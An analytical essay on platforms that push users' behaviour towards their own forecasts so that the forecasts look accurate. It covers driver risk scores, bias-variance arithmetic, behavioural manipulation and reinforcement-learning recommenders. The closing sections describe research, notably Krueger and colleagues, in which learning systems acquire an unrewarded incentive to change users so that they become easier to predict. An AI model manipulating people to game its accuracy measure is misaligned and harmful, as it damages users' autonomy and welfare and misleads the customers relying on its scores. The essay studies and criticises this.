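Shmueli and Tafti consider three kinds of model, using an invented chart of drivers' risk against their daily driving distance. The true relationship is a curve, but the model is a straight line. The line overestimates risk at some distances, underestimates it at others, and is correct where it crosses the curve.

**Low bias, large training sample.** A deep neural network trained on a very large amount of data fits this case. Its bias and model variance are both small, so the best average push is small too. Where the model is already right on average, any average push adds to the error, and the company gains only if the smaller spread reduces the error by more than that. With a correct forecast of 20, cutting the standard deviation from 5 to 3 lowers the error by 16, but an average push of 4 in either direction would cancel that gain.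 The company would do best to leave the average alone while prompting light users to do more and heavy users to do less, so an average push of zero could hide a lot of interference with individual drivers.

**High bias, large training sample.** Simple methods such as linear regression or shallow decision trees can be badly wrong however much data they have. The platform then has to shift behaviour by as much as the bias. In the chart, the company would make drivers behave more riskily where the line is too high and more safely where it is too low. These effects could cancel out across the showcase sample, and total app use would then look normal.

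A platform that pushes behaviour strongly can thus do as well with a crude model as it would with a good model and no pushing. Shmueli and Tafti also conclude that a platform that intends to push still has reason to invest in better predictions, because they reduce how much it has to change people's behaviour.

**High variance.** A flexible model trained on a small sample gives erratic predictions. Shmueli and Tafti expect pushing to help less here. Even if the company cancels the bias and reduces the noise, the gain may be negligible compared with the model variance, which pushing does not change in their formula. This argument depends on a questionable step in the derivation. They also argue that pushes towards an erratic forecast may be erratic in size or even direction, so an automated system would take longer to learn which ones work.

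### A problem with the derivation

The model variance measures how much the forecast would vary if the company had trained the model on different drivers. In their appendix, Shmueli and Tafti treat the modified average $f_{do}$ as constant while the forecast varies in this way, and they treat the modified noise as independent of the forecast. But their rule for choosing notifications uses the forecast, so the modified behaviour depends on it. If a different training sample had led the model to predict 36 instead of 30, the company would have pushed the drivers towards 36.

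The following check is not in their paper. Suppose the company can move each driver a fraction $k$ of the way from what the driver would have done to what the model predicted:

$$\tilde y = y + k(\hat f - y)$$

Subtracting the forecast from both sides gives

$$\tilde y - \hat f = (1-k)(y - \hat f)$$

Every driver's error is now $1-k$ times what it would have been. Squaring and averaging gives

$$\widetilde{\text{EPE}} = (1-k)^2\left(\sigma^2 + \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Var}(\hat f)\right)$$

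So the whole error shrinks, including the part from model variance. The published formula is correct for the noise and the bias but leaves the variance at its full size.

Suppose that the forecast of 30 is the average of forecasts from many possible training samples, and that those forecasts have a standard deviation of 6. Their variance of 36 raises the unmodified error to 161. If the company moves drivers halfway to whatever its model predicts, the error falls to a quarter of that, about 40, whereas the published formula gives about 67. If the company could move drivers all the way, the error would be zero, but the formula gives 36.

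The company uses only one trained model in the trial, and it can push drivers towards that model's forecast even if the forecast is mostly an accident of the training data. This weakens the argument that pushing is of little use when model variance is high. The other argument still holds, because an erratic forecast may require large and inconsistent pushes that are hard to achieve.

The check assumes that everyone moves the same fraction of the way towards the forecast, but people may resist a large push more than a small one. The laboratory experiments with star ratings also give some reason for caution, because people's ratings shifted with the displayed number without clustering much more tightly around it. The calculation also assumes that the company can respond to each driver's own behaviour. If it knew only the driver's type and the forecast, it could move the type's average towards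 the forecast but couldn't reduce the noise, and the error would be $\sigma^2 + (1-k)^2(\text{Bias}^2 + \text{Var}(\hat f))$.

Shmueli and Tafti's formula is exact when applied to one trained model at a time. The model variance is then zero, and the bias is the gap between the true average and that model's prediction. The table of phone use above uses the formula this way, so its figures are unaffected. This version is also the relevant one for the insurer, because it is considering scores from a single model.

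### Why the accuracy may not carry over to new users

If the insurer buys the scores, it will use them on drivers who were not in the trial. The company tuned its notifications to the trial drivers for a particular week, and it has little reason to continue after the sale. New drivers of the same type still use their phones 20 times an hour, and the model still predicts 30. The error for them is 125, which is five times the error the insurer saw in the trial if the company only shifted the average, and about fourteen times if it also reduced the spread.

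The drivers in the showcase sample may keep their new habits, but that won't make the forecasts for other drivers more accurate. Shmueli and Tafti point out that to get the accuracy it saw in the trial, the insurer would have to buy the behaviour modification as well as the predictions. The company could instead keep pushing all the drivers it scores towards its forecasts. The forecasts might then stay as accurate as they were in the trial, but the insurer would be paying for forecasts that the company was making come true, with or without the insurer's knowledge.

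Forecasters normally worry about changes in the world after they train a model, because such changes tend to increase its errors. Here the platform reduces its errors by changing people's behaviour, and the problem appears when it stops doing so.

Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, studied a more general version of this problem. Earlier work on performative prediction mostly considered how a whole population reacts to a model. Rodemann and colleagues distinguish the population from the sample used to train or test the model, and allow either or both to react. For example, a company might test a route-planning model on selected users in San Francisco before releasing it across the Bay Area. The company wants to know how large the model's errors could be after release, even though the test users have already changed their routes in response to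 it.

In the worst case, the San Francisco drivers trust the app and make its predictions come true, while drivers in the rest of the Bay Area distrust it and make its predictions false. The company then sees small errors in its test and large ones after the release.

Something similar could happen to the insurer. Suppose it charges drivers with high scores more, and they respond by cutting their phone use from 20 times an hour to 15. The forecast of 30 is then wrong by 15 on average, and the expected error is 250, ten times the 25 from the trial. In this invented case, the higher premiums made the forecast less accurate among the insurer's own drivers, even though the notifications had made it look right in the showcase sample.

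Rodemann and colleagues proved upper limits on how much worse a model can do on the population than on the sample. The limits depend heavily on the share of people in the sample whose data changed in response to the predictions. Testing on more people usually gives a forecaster a stronger guarantee. But when predictions affect the sample and not the population, one of the limits shrinks to zero as the sample grows only if the share of people who changed also shrinks to zero. If the ride-sharing company pushes the same proportion of drivers in a larger trial, the insurer's estimate will be more precise but still biased.

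Rodemann and colleagues illustrated the limits with German employment records. In one group of 60,147 people who had lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 (3%) had some change in their recorded data within two weeks. For a model predicting who would stay unemployed, the limit on the extra error was about 0.30 in logarithmic loss, with 95% confidence. This is a large allowance, since always predicting 50% scores 0.69. Sampling uncertainty accounted for 0.01 of the limit, and the 3% whose data had changed accounted for the other 0.29. The records contained no actual predictions, and the researchers present the exercise only as an illustration.

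In a second exercise, Rodemann and colleagues simulated an employment agency that sends the people at highest predicted risk on training courses, and assumed that everyone who took a course found a job. The guarantee became weaker as the agency sent a larger share of people. The agency would help more people but learn less about what happens to those it doesn't help. They describe this as a general trade-off between changing people and learning about them.

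The same trade-off would affect the ride-sharing company if it retrained its model on data from the trial week. The data would show drivers of this type using their phones 30 times an hour, which would confirm the mistaken forecast. For the best guarantee, Rodemann and colleagues recommend keeping the model trained on the original data and using the changes in the sample only to estimate how strongly the population will react. The ride-sharing company could do this, but the insurer could not, because it doesn't know how many drivers changed their behaviour.

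These results set upper limits on the errors but don't predict their actual size, and they rely on mathematical assumptions, including some about the shape of the error measure. They also apply to honest companies. A company could see misleadingly good test results just because its test users trusted it more than other people do.

### Yes/no outcomes and several forecast dates

Many prediction products give the probability of a yes/no outcome, such as a purchase. Shmueli and Tafti derive their formula only for outcomes that vary continuously, like phone use, and leave yes/no outcomes to later research. They do say that the platform would push towards whichever outcome it has predicted to be more likely.

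A small calculation, again not theirs, shows why this differs from making the forecast come true. Suppose a shopper has a 30% chance of buying something and the platform has predicted 60%. Count a purchase as 1 and no purchase as 0. If the true probability is $p$ and the forecast is $q$, the expected squared error is

$$p(1-p) + (p-q)^2$$

This is 0.30 if the platform does nothing. If the platform raises the shopper's chance of buying to 60%, exactly as predicted, the error falls to 0.24. But if it makes the purchase certain, the error falls further, to 0.16. With phone use, the company could change the average without changing the noise. With a yes/no outcome, the noise is $p(1-p)$, which depends on the average and disappears when the outcome is certain. The best push is therefore no longer the one that cancels the bias. (A platform that went this far would risk exposure, since a customer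 might notice that everyone with a 60% forecast had bought something.)

The customer may instead measure accuracy by, for example, counting how often the platform was right. Bias and variance then no longer simply add together. Shmueli and Tafti note that, even when the platform does not push behaviour, the two multiply each other's effects and researchers disagree about the role each plays. Heskes (2025), in *Bias-variance decompositions*, proved that right-or-wrong scoring has no clean split into bias and variance. The same is true of the average absolute error, so the formula would not apply even to the driver scores if the insurer asked for that figure instead of the squared error.

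*A Generalized Bias-Variance Decomposition for Bregman Divergences* (2025) derives error as a sum of noise, bias and variance for Bregman divergences, a family of error measures that includes squared error and the logarithmic loss forecasters often use for probabilities. This result could be a starting point for a formula for probability forecasts under behaviour modification. Such a formula would have to allow for the noise changing with the average, and for the modified behaviour depending on the trained model.

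The formula also covers only one forecast date. Shmueli and Tafti mention a platform that wants to demonstrate its next-day and next-week forecasts at the same time. A push that helps one forecast may spoil the other. Suppose a driver normally uses the phone 20 times an hour, and the ride-sharing company predicts 30 times an hour for tomorrow and an average of 20 for the week. If it pushes the driver up to 30 tomorrow and then stops, the week's average is about 21.4, assuming equal driving time each day. For both forecasts to come true, it has to keep the driver to about 18.3 for the other six days, which is harder if the first day's notifications have started a habit.

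## Who gains and who is harmed?

A platform gains from a predict-then-modify strategy whenever better accuracy figures help it sell its forecasts. The customer may gain or lose, depending on why it wants the forecasts. The effect on the user depends mostly on whether the behaviour the platform predicted is good for her.

| What the customer wants | Example | Effect on the customer | Effect on the user |
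|---|---|---|---|
| The predicted behaviour | A shop wants purchases | Gains if the platform pushes people towards buying | May lose money, time or choice, or may find something she likes |
| To prevent the predicted behaviour | A health service wants fewer people to fall ill | Loses if people with high scores get worse | Harm if her score is high, possible benefit if it is low |
| Certainty, for pricing or planning | An insurer sets premiums | May gain whatever happens to users | Depends on the forecast |
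| Scores for people the platform no longer pushes | An insurer scores new drivers | Pays for accuracy that disappears | May pay a price based on a wrong score |

One customer can fit several rows. An insurer may want fewer crashes, predictable costs and scores that work on new drivers.

### When the customer wants the predicted behaviour

Suppose a platform forecasts that 100 of the next 1,000 visitors to a shop's website will buy something, when only 80 would have done so. If it gets another twenty people to buy, the forecast comes true and the shop has twenty extra sales. If it had forecast 60, it would have had to put twenty buyers off. The shop therefore gains only when the forecast was too high, which gives a platform that intends to push people a reason to forecast high in the first place. (In Shmueli and Tafti's version, the forecasts come from an ordinary model with no such motive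 behind it.)

Some of the twenty extra buyers may regret the purchase, and others may be glad. *Data, Competition, and Digital Platforms* (Bergemann and Bonatti, 2024) analyses a monopolist platform that sells targeted adverts. In their model, the most profitable advertising campaign matches products to people's preferences efficiently, and sellers offer better quality at lower unit prices on the platform than elsewhere. The platform also uses its information to strengthen its bargaining power, so it may keep much of the gain. Influence over purchases can therefore be good for users, but it is harder to determine when it isn't.

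### When more data makes users worse off

*When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2025) uses a mathematical model to show when a platform that predicts people better will help them and when it will exploit them. The platform in the model aims to increase sales, not to make its forecasts look accurate, so this is not a predict-then-modify strategy.

At each moment the platform offers the user one of several products at a price. Each product is either good or bad, and she can only find out which by using it. A bad product eventually disappoints her, while a good one never does. But a bad product can be *glossy*, meaning that something attractive about it hides its faults for a while. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of mobile games such as Candy Crush, which attract people with sophisticated graphics and often let them win early on, while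 the company makes its money from in-game purchases.

The longer a product goes without disappointing the user, the more confident she becomes that it is good and the more she will pay for it. The platform always charges exactly what she thinks the product is worth. She knows that some bad products are glossy and allows for this, but she doesn't know which ones.

Without extra data, the platform knows no more than the consumer about what the products are worth to her. It offers whichever product she thinks is most promising until that one disappoints her, then moves on to the next. She breaks even on average because she pays what she believes each product is worth, and her beliefs are right on average.

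With data on many similar users, the platform can work out which products are glossy for a user, meaning that they are bad but their flaws are hidden at first. She doesn't realise that the platform knows this, so she infers nothing from its choice of product. The platform has a reason to offer her something else, because a glossy product will eventually disappoint her. But it also has a reason to offer the glossy product and keep raising the price, because nothing will shake her confidence until the flaws show.

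Acemoglu and colleagues proved that the extra data benefits both the platform and the user if a product's superficial appeal wears off quickly enough. If the appeal lasts long enough, the platform gains, but the user loses more than the platform gains.

This example uses invented numbers that are not from the paper. A good product is worth £10 a month to the user and a bad one is worth nothing. She thinks products A and B each have an even chance of being good. Half of bad products start out glossy, and no good ones do. A bad product without gloss takes a month on average to disappoint her. The platform knows that A is not glossy, which makes it two-thirds likely to be good, and that B is glossy and therefore bad. Future money and benefits are discounted at 10% a month, so the averages below give more weight to early months.

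| How long the gloss lasts | Product offered first | Platform's average monthly income | User's average monthly gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forever | A | £6.47 | +£0.20 |
| Forever | B | £6.49 | −£6.49 |
| No time at all | A | £6.65 | +£0.02 |
| No time at all | B | £6.49 | −£0.43 |

If the gloss lasts forever, the platform offers B, which earns it an extra 2p a month and costs the user £6.69. If the gloss disappears at once, the platform offers A, which is also better for the user. Without the data, the platform could not have told the two products apart and might have started with B.

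In this example, the platform gains very little by exploiting the user, because A would have earned it almost as much. Even a small fine or a slight loss of reputation could outweigh that gain. Harm to users can therefore be large even when the platform profits little from it, though the balance would be different with other numbers.

Offering more products can make the user worse off. With the numbers above, each product has a 25% chance of being glossy, so the chance that at least one is glossy rises from 44% with two products to 94% with ten. Acemoglu and colleagues proved that adding a product lowers the user's welfare if gloss lasts long enough, she starts with similar opinions of all the products, and the platform already offers more than a certain number of them.

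The model assumes that the platform can identify glossy products perfectly and that all glossy products are bad. Acemoglu and colleagues say their main results still hold if they relax these assumptions. The model can't show how long gloss lasts in real products, so it doesn't show whether users of any actual platform gain or lose.

### When the customer wants to prevent the predicted behaviour

Shmueli and Tafti worry most about risk scores, because the platform and the customer want opposite outcomes. The customer buys a forecast of a bad event to prevent or avoid that event, but the platform can look accurate by making it happen. Besides the drivers, Shmueli and Tafti give three examples, all hypothetical.

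The first involves a health app that aims to reduce stress. Its maker wants forecasts of people's mental-health risk so that it can help those most at risk. The platform supplying the forecasts can make its predictions of high risk come true by worsening these people's mental health. Shmueli and Tafti suggest that if the platform had predicted that someone would become depressed, it could show that person depressing news, gloomy posts from friends and adverts related to depression.

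In another example, a security or social services agency is considering buying scores that predict criminal behaviour from a platform, and the platform nudges people with high scores towards crime during the trial. Shmueli and Tafti don't say which nudges would do this. This example is the least plausible of the three, since getting someone to commit a burglary is much harder than getting them to open an app. But it does show how accuracy can conflict with an agency's purpose, because the platform would make its predictions more accurate by increasing the risk of crime. *Interventions over Predictions* (Barabas, Virza and colleagues, 2018) proposes that machine learning in criminal justice should move from predicting risk to reducing it.

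The last example is a government that wants to know which citizens are likely to become severely ill with Covid-19. A platform demonstrating such scores could make people more likely to be infected by encouraging them to meet others and travel to crowded places, or less likely by discouraging this. But severe illness also depends heavily on age and existing illnesses, which notifications can't change, so the platform could make its forecasts come true only roughly.

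The harm in these examples extends beyond users to people who may never have used the platform. Crimes have victims, infected people infect others, and a driver looking at a phone may hit a pedestrian.

A platform that wants accuracy would also have reason to steer people with low scores away from crime. For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, the expected squared error given earlier equals $q^2 + p(1-2q)$, where $q$ is the forecast and $p$ the true probability. When $q$ is below 50%, the error falls as $p$ falls, so the platform does best to prevent the outcome. Suppose 1,000 people each have a 5% chance of committing a crime, and the platform predicts 5% for each. The average error is 0.0475 if it leaves them alone and 0.0025 if it prevents all the crimes. The platform would have reason to push only people with scores above 50% towards crime. There may be few of them if the outcome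 is rare, but they are the people the agency most wanted to keep out of trouble.

This protection depends on how the customer measures accuracy. If an agency checked whether about 50 of the 1,000 people with 5% scores went on to offend, the platform would have to let about 50 of them offend to pass. The protection also disappears if the outcome is a position on a scale, such as a stress score, because the platform then has a reason to raise the stress of anyone who is calmer than it predicted.

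### When the customer wants certainty

Shmueli and Tafti treat an insurer as a customer that wants to avoid high-risk drivers. But an insurer that can set each driver's premium may not mind a risky driver if it knows about the risk. Suppose it charges expected claims plus 20%. A driver expected to cost £500 pays £600, leaving £100, and one expected to cost £1,000 pays £1,200, leaving £200. The insurer loses money if it underestimates the risk and charges £600 to a driver who costs £1,000. It would therefore be happy for drivers to behave as their scores predict, even if those scores were high, provided the scores stayed accurate and competition didn't force it to cut its margin. The conflict between platform and insurer is then weaker than Shmueli and Tafti suggest. This is worse for drivers, because neither company has a financial reason to stop the platform pushing them towards their predicted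 risk.

Other customers want certainty so they can plan. A supermarket that knows how many ready meals it will sell can throw fewer away, and shoppers may hardly notice a small push towards the predicted number.

The stakes are higher in elections. Shmueli and Tafti list political consulting firms among the customers for predictions, and voting among the behaviours that platforms modify. A campaign might buy turnout forecasts to decide which streets to canvass. The platform could make the forecasts more accurate by showing fewer reminders to vote to people it had predicted would stay at home. The campaign would waste fewer visits, but some people who would have voted would not, and the result might change for everyone else.

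### When the customer buys accuracy that disappears

After a trial, the customer usually applies the scores to people whose behavior the platform isn't modifying. In the driver example, the error for these people was at least five times as large as the error the insurer saw in the trial.

Inaccurate scores cost the insurer and some drivers money. If the model overestimates how much a careful driver uses her phone, she pays for a risk she doesn't pose, even though the platform never tried to change her behaviour. She would find this hard to challenge, because the insurer could point to a successful trial of the scores.

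Honest competitors also lose. In Shmueli and Tafti's example, the insurer may use the accuracy figures to compare platforms, so it could turn down a company with a better model because a rival had pushed its drivers to behave as its worse model predicted.

Shmueli and Tafti ask whether the customer is complicit or deceived if the platform instead keeps pushing everyone it scores. A deceived customer might also struggle to switch suppliers, because people would be behaving as the first platform had predicted. Another company's forecasts for the same people could then look wrong even if they came from a better model.

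### When the push does no harm

Pushing people towards a predicted outcome is sometimes harmless or useful. If a delivery firm predicts that a parcel will come at 15:00 and pays the courier to arrive on time, the person waiting at home benefits, as long as the courier doesn't speed. A driver with a low risk score might get fewer notifications and be safer as a result.

People get these benefits only when the forecast happens to match what is good for them. If a company predicts that a driver will use her phone five times an hour, making that forecast come true helps her if she would otherwise have used it ten times, but gives the company a reason to distract her if she would have used it only twice.

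### The argument from autonomy

The harms described so far are losses of money, health, safety or votes. Another objection is that the strategy wrongs people even when they lose none of these, because it interferes with their autonomy, their capacity to decide for themselves how to live.

The argument is that the platform acts on a person's thoughts or feelings without her knowledge, so she can't consider whether she agrees or try to resist. It picks a target number without asking what she wants, then adjusts her to fit it, as an engineer might adjust a machine to match its specification. Shmueli and Tafti contrast this with the original purpose of behaviour modification in psychology, which was to improve some aspect of the person's life.

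The objection is strongest for people who are trying to change. Forecasts rely on past behaviour, so a platform will probably predict that someone who has just given up gambling will gamble a lot. To make that forecast come true, the platform would have to get her gambling again. The further she moves from her old habits, the larger the forecast error and the more the platform gains by pushing her back.

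The strategy could also affect what people believe about themselves. *Beyond Our Behavior* (Greene and Shmueli, 2020) argues that recommender systems can shape users' self-understanding and identity. If a platform predicted that someone would be anxious and then showed her worrying posts, she might conclude that she was an anxious person, without knowing that the posts had contributed to her anxiety. *Taking the Person Seriously* (Greene, Shmueli and Ray, 2023) extends the concern to personalisation by reinforcement learning in general, arguing that it could reduce personal autonomy and destabilise social and political systems. These arguments concern possible harms and don't measure how much autonomy people have lost.

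### Do people become more alike?

Shmueli and Tafti also say that behaviour modification can make people behave more alike. This follows from their formula, in which one way to reduce prediction error is to reduce the differences in behaviour between people with the same recorded traits. Critics of platforms may see this as a loss in itself, because the differences the records don't capture are part of what makes people individuals.

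However, the formula doesn't imply that everyone becomes more alike. Suppose a charity's website has two equally common types of user, who give £20 and £40 on average, and gifts within each type have a standard deviation of £10. Across all users, the standard deviation is about £14. If the site forecast each type's average and could bring every gift exactly to its forecast, the overall standard deviation would fall to £10. But if a poor model forecast £10 and £50, bringing gifts to those forecasts would raise it to £20. Users of the same type would all give the same amount, but the gap between the two types would double.

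People would therefore come to resemble the platform's categories, which could make society more uniform or more divided. Shmueli and Tafti do not measure either effect.

### Doesn't all design influence people?

A defender of platforms can reply that every design influences behaviour. A news feed has to put something first, and whatever goes first gets more attention. Personalisation can also help people find what they want. Castro (2026), in *How Personalization Drives Consumer Choice and Autonomy*, published by a technology-policy think tank, argues that policymakers should ensure personalisation strengthens transparency, accountability and user control, and should not hold back its development.

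This reply does show that influence alone can't be the objection. Acceptable and objectionable influence differ in what the platform hides and how it chooses the target. Suppose a woman aims to walk 10,000 steps a day and her fitness app sends her reminders when she falls behind. The app influences her behaviour, but she chose the goal and knows what the reminders are for. Now suppose the app has predicted that she will walk 4,000 steps, and the company that runs it wants the prediction to look accurate. The app sends reminders on lazy days but not on active ones, or suggests a film when she is about to go for a long walk. She might get many of the same messages, but their purpose would now be to make a forecast she has never seen come true.

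Concealment and the choice of target are separate problems. An ordinary advert serves the seller, but people know its purpose and can discount what they read. If the woman knew about the fitness app's 4,000-step target, she could ignore the messages or delete the app, but the target would still have nothing to do with her health.

Acemoglu and colleagues' model illustrates how much concealment can matter. Users in the model don't realise that the platform knows which products are glossy. If they did, they might treat any offer other than the product they already thought best as a sign of manipulation, and the platform couldn't use its extra information. That would protect them from long-lasting gloss, but it would also stop the platform from steering them away from bad products.

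Transparency has mixed effects in other models too. In *Algorithm Transparency and Search Manipulation* (2026), a platform knows more than the consumer about how well products suit her and chooses which one to display prominently. Compared with the outcome the platform would prefer if its algorithm were secret, transparency helps her when she starts with moderate expectations of the products, but harms her when her expectations are low and looking further would be too burdensome.

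As with predict-then-modify, people using many ordinary feeds rarely know why they see a particular post, and the platform may have chosen it to keep them scrolling. So part of the case against predict-then-modify also applies to much of what platforms already do. But a platform that maximises time or clicks has to show people something they will respond to, and a shop that wants sales has to offer something they will buy. By contrast, a platform using predict-then-modify can try to make a forecast come true even when neither the user nor the customer wants it to.

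## Would a reinforcement-learning system do this without being told to?

A reinforcement-learning system would push users towards a forecast if a platform rewarded it for doing so. Platforms usually reward such systems for clicks, watch time or sales, which often leads them to move users away from a forecast. In experiments with simulated users, however, systems have learned to change those users' interests or behaviour without being designed to, and in one experiment this coincided with more accurate predictions.

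### The loop on a platform

A reinforcement-learning system on a platform repeats three steps. It reads the *state*, which is what the platform has recorded about the user and her situation. It chooses an *action*, such as showing a post or sending a notification at a certain time. It then receives a *reward*, a number the platform calculates from what the user does next. Over many rounds, the system learns a *policy*, a rule for choosing an action in each state.

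*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) describes a typical reinforcement-learning recommender for news. The state might be the number of clicks on each category of article over the last hour, six hours and day. The action is recommending an article or a bundle of articles, and the reward depends on clicks or likes.

The system can't find good actions without trying some that look bad. A common method is to take the action with the best record most of the time, say 90%, and a random one otherwise. According to Greene and colleagues, Facebook's News Feed works similarly. It starts with ranking rules that engineers wrote by hand and adjusts as users respond, and it can also show a small share of users lower-rated posts to learn more about their tastes.

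The platform also sets a *discount factor*, which determines how much future rewards count. At 0.9, a click ten rounds from now is worth about a third of a click now. At zero, the system counts only the next reward, and engineers call it *myopic*.

In the driver story, the state would include the forecast for the driver and her current app use, and the action would be to send a notification or not. Suppose the company predicts she will use her phone 30 times an hour, and she is now at 22. If the reward is minus the squared gap between the forecast and her actual use, the system scores −64. If a notification brings her up to 27, the score rises to −9, and the system becomes more likely to send similar notifications to similar drivers.

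### Why the method suits the task

Shmueli and Tafti name three features that make reinforcement learning suitable for a predict-then-modify strategy. First, it intervenes, whereas an ordinary forecasting model only produces a number. Second, it learns online, from users' responses as they arrive, so during the trial week it could find that one driver reacts to discounts and another to messages about friends. Third, it can handle delayed reward. If a notification on Monday starts a habit that affects the result on Sunday, the system can learn to attribute part of that result to the notification.

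A platform can vary the content, format and timing of what it sends, the device it sends it to, and the kind of encouragement or pressure it uses. Testing every combination by hand would take far too many experiments.

But a week may be too short for the system to learn all this. If the company makes five decisions a day about each of 1,000 drivers, the system has only 35,000 decisions to learn from. Greene and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning needs far more behavioural data than earlier methods, partly because most attempts only show what doesn't work.

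The company could train the system beforehand on records of other drivers. Shmueli and Tafti think such training would probably have a different aim, such as engagement, and would miss each driver's individual reactions. But whatever the original reward was, the company could calculate a new one from the old records, because they show which notifications drivers received and how they responded. It could then start the week with a workable policy and refine it for each driver.

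Greene and colleagues look at personalisation by reinforcement learning more broadly and identify five features that they consider dangerous:

- It adapts to users quickly and automatically. In one advertising system, software adjusted the direction of a model's gaze in real time to influence where people looked and clicked.
- It needs huge amounts of data on behaviour, including scrolling and pauses that people hardly notice making. This gives platforms a reason to store as much as they can.
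- Nobody can specify in advance what data it will collect, because it chooses some of its actions at random.
- It can change people's habits without their knowledge or consent.
- It can find harmful ways to improve a business measure. For example, a system judged only on accuracy might change its users so that they are easier to predict.

The accuracy example comes close to predict-then-modify. Greene and colleagues take it from two simulation studies described below, one of them by Kasirzadeh and Evans.

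### What platforms reward

Shmueli and Tafti think the strategy is "likely to occur", partly because reinforcement learning is increasingly used. But that makes the strategy more likely only if companies reward their systems for matching a forecast, and the systems in the published examples are rewarded for other things. Shmueli and Tafti describe the notification system in this table, and Greene and colleagues describe the others.

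| System | Date of the description cited | What the system selects | What it aims for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook notifications | 2018 | Push notifications | Clicks on the notifications |
| Facebook News Feed | 2019 | Posts and their order | Clicks and time spent |
| Adverts with adjustable faces | 2020 | Direction of the model's gaze | Clicks and sales |
| TikTok | 2021 | Videos | Time spent and users who keep coming back |
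| ChatGPT | 2022 | Text | A high score from a model trained on human rankings of answers |

None of these aims depends on how closely a user's behaviour matches an earlier forecast. The descriptions are several years old, and the companies may have changed their rewards since. Shmueli and Tafti also cite LinkedIn's use of *bandit algorithms* to place adverts and Yahoo's use of them to choose news stories. These algorithms are a simpler form of reinforcement learning that considers only the immediate reward.

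Platforms have a good commercial reason to reward engagement. Kasirzadeh and Evans report that reinforcement learning has produced significantly more engagement than older methods in research on news and social media. A company that rewarded the same system for accurate predictions would lose some of those clicks whenever the system had predicted that a user would not click.

Rewarding a system for sales encourages the same behavior as rewarding it for accurate predictions with some users, but not with others. Suppose 1,000 people visit a shop's website. The platform predicts that 500 of them each have an 80% chance of buying something, but their true chance is 70%. It correctly predicts a 10% chance for the other 500. A system rewarded for sales then raises everyone's chance of buying by ten percentage points, which makes the first prediction correct and the second too low.

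| Visitors | Forecast | Chance of buying if left alone | Expected squared error | Chance after the push | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely buyers | 80% | 70% | 0.22 | 80% | 0.16 |
| Unlikely buyers | 10% | 10% | 0.09 | 20% | 0.17 |
| Everyone | – | 40% | 0.155 | 50% | 0.165 |

The shop gets 100 extra sales, and the forecasts look slightly worse. A system rewarded for accuracy would also encourage likely buyers but discourage unlikely ones. If it stopped the unlikely buyers from buying altogether, the forecast error for that group would fall to 0.01.

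As with the crime scores, encouraging the behaviour reduces the squared error only for people with forecasts above 50%. Most visitors to a shop's website probably have forecasts well below that, so a system rewarded for sales would make most of the forecasts less accurate.

A system rewarded for engagement would try to increase everyone's app use. For a driver who would otherwise use her phone 20 times an hour, this would bring her use closer to a forecast of 30 but further from a forecast of 10. The system would have little reason to make the lower forecast come true by sending her fewer notifications.

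A platform that constantly pushes its users can also forecast what they will do accurately without steering them towards the forecast. If the company trained its forecasting model on drivers who were already getting engagement notifications, the forecasts would include the usual effect of those notifications and would remain accurate as long as the company kept sending them.

The strategy Shmueli and Tafti describe requires someone to store the forecasts, feed them into the system that chooses the notifications, and define the reward as how closely users' behavior matches them. A team under pressure to win a contract might do this, but it is hard to see how it would happen just because a platform uses reinforcement learning for something else. The argument therefore shows that a company could build such a system, but gives little support to the claim that companies are likely to.

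### Matching a forecast and becoming easier to predict

Moving someone's behaviour towards one forecast is different from making them easier to predict in general. Suppose 30% of the articles a woman chooses to read are about football, and on Monday a news app forecasts the same share for the coming week. The app then shows her so much football that she stops reading anything else. New forecasts can now be perfect, because she always chooses football, but the expected squared error of Monday's forecast has risen from 0.21 to 0.49.

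A platform can also make its audience easier to predict by driving away the people it predicts badly. This would help a news site that measures its accuracy on whoever visits that day. But it would not help the ride-sharing company in its trial, because the company has already given the insurer a list of drivers and has to account for each of them.

Making a user easier to predict has more lasting effects than pushing them towards a particular forecast. It improves every later forecast about that user, including those by other companies with similar data, while a push towards Monday's forecast may be useless by the following Monday. It also doesn't require anyone to store a forecast and reward a system for matching it. An ordinary system that learns to predict clicks is already trained to be accurate, and it may be able to become more accurate by steering people as well as by learning about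 them.

### How a training method can reveal a hidden incentive

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested when a system would modify the behaviour it predicts without being told to. An auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a population or its behaviour caused by the algorithm making predictions about it. Such a shift can be good, as when a collision alarm makes its own prediction false by helping a driver avoid the crash.

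Krueger and colleagues say that an incentive is present if some behaviour would improve a system's performance. It is *hidden* if the system would not learn that behaviour even with unlimited training. Ordinary training tends to hide the incentive to change users because it adjusts the model to reduce the error of each prediction and ignores how that prediction might affect users later.

The researchers suspected that a popular technique, *population-based training*, would reveal the incentive. It trains many copies of a system at once. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth, usually with small random changes to the training settings. If one copy happens to make its users more predictable, it will perform well and get copied, even though the ordinary training never rewarded it for changing them.

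#### Two small tests

Krueger and colleagues first built two tests simple enough that any system able to act on the incentive should do so.

In the first test, a program predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the most accurate prediction is zero for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly zero in the next round. The program can therefore make its next task easier by accepting a larger error now. Programs with ordinary training predicted values close to zero, but those with population-based training and a large population often learned to make the worse prediction and benefit from it in the next round.

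The second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate. In this version, a program plays against its own previous move. Betrayal always adds half a point to its reward in the current round and takes a full point from its reward in the next. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to zero, so the program was meant to maximize only its current reward and always betray. Cooperation was the warning sign, because the program was then giving up reward now to improve its circumstances later.

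Programs with ordinary training almost always betrayed, while those with population-based training often cooperated, especially when the population was large and the copying frequent. They cooperated even when copying took place after every round, so a longer time horizon can't be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues suggest that copying also favors cooperating programs because a program that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round too, and so tends to have a higher score.

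To check this, the researchers ran Q-learning without any copying and kept the discount factor at zero. Q-learning is a reinforcement-learning method that estimates the value of each action. In 10 of 30 runs, the program came to cooperate most of the time, but only when the researchers gave it a particular starting position and an artificial memory of one earlier round. Without these, it always learned to betray. Even so, the result shows that a discount factor of zero doesn't guarantee that a system will ignore its effects on the future.

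#### The simulated news site

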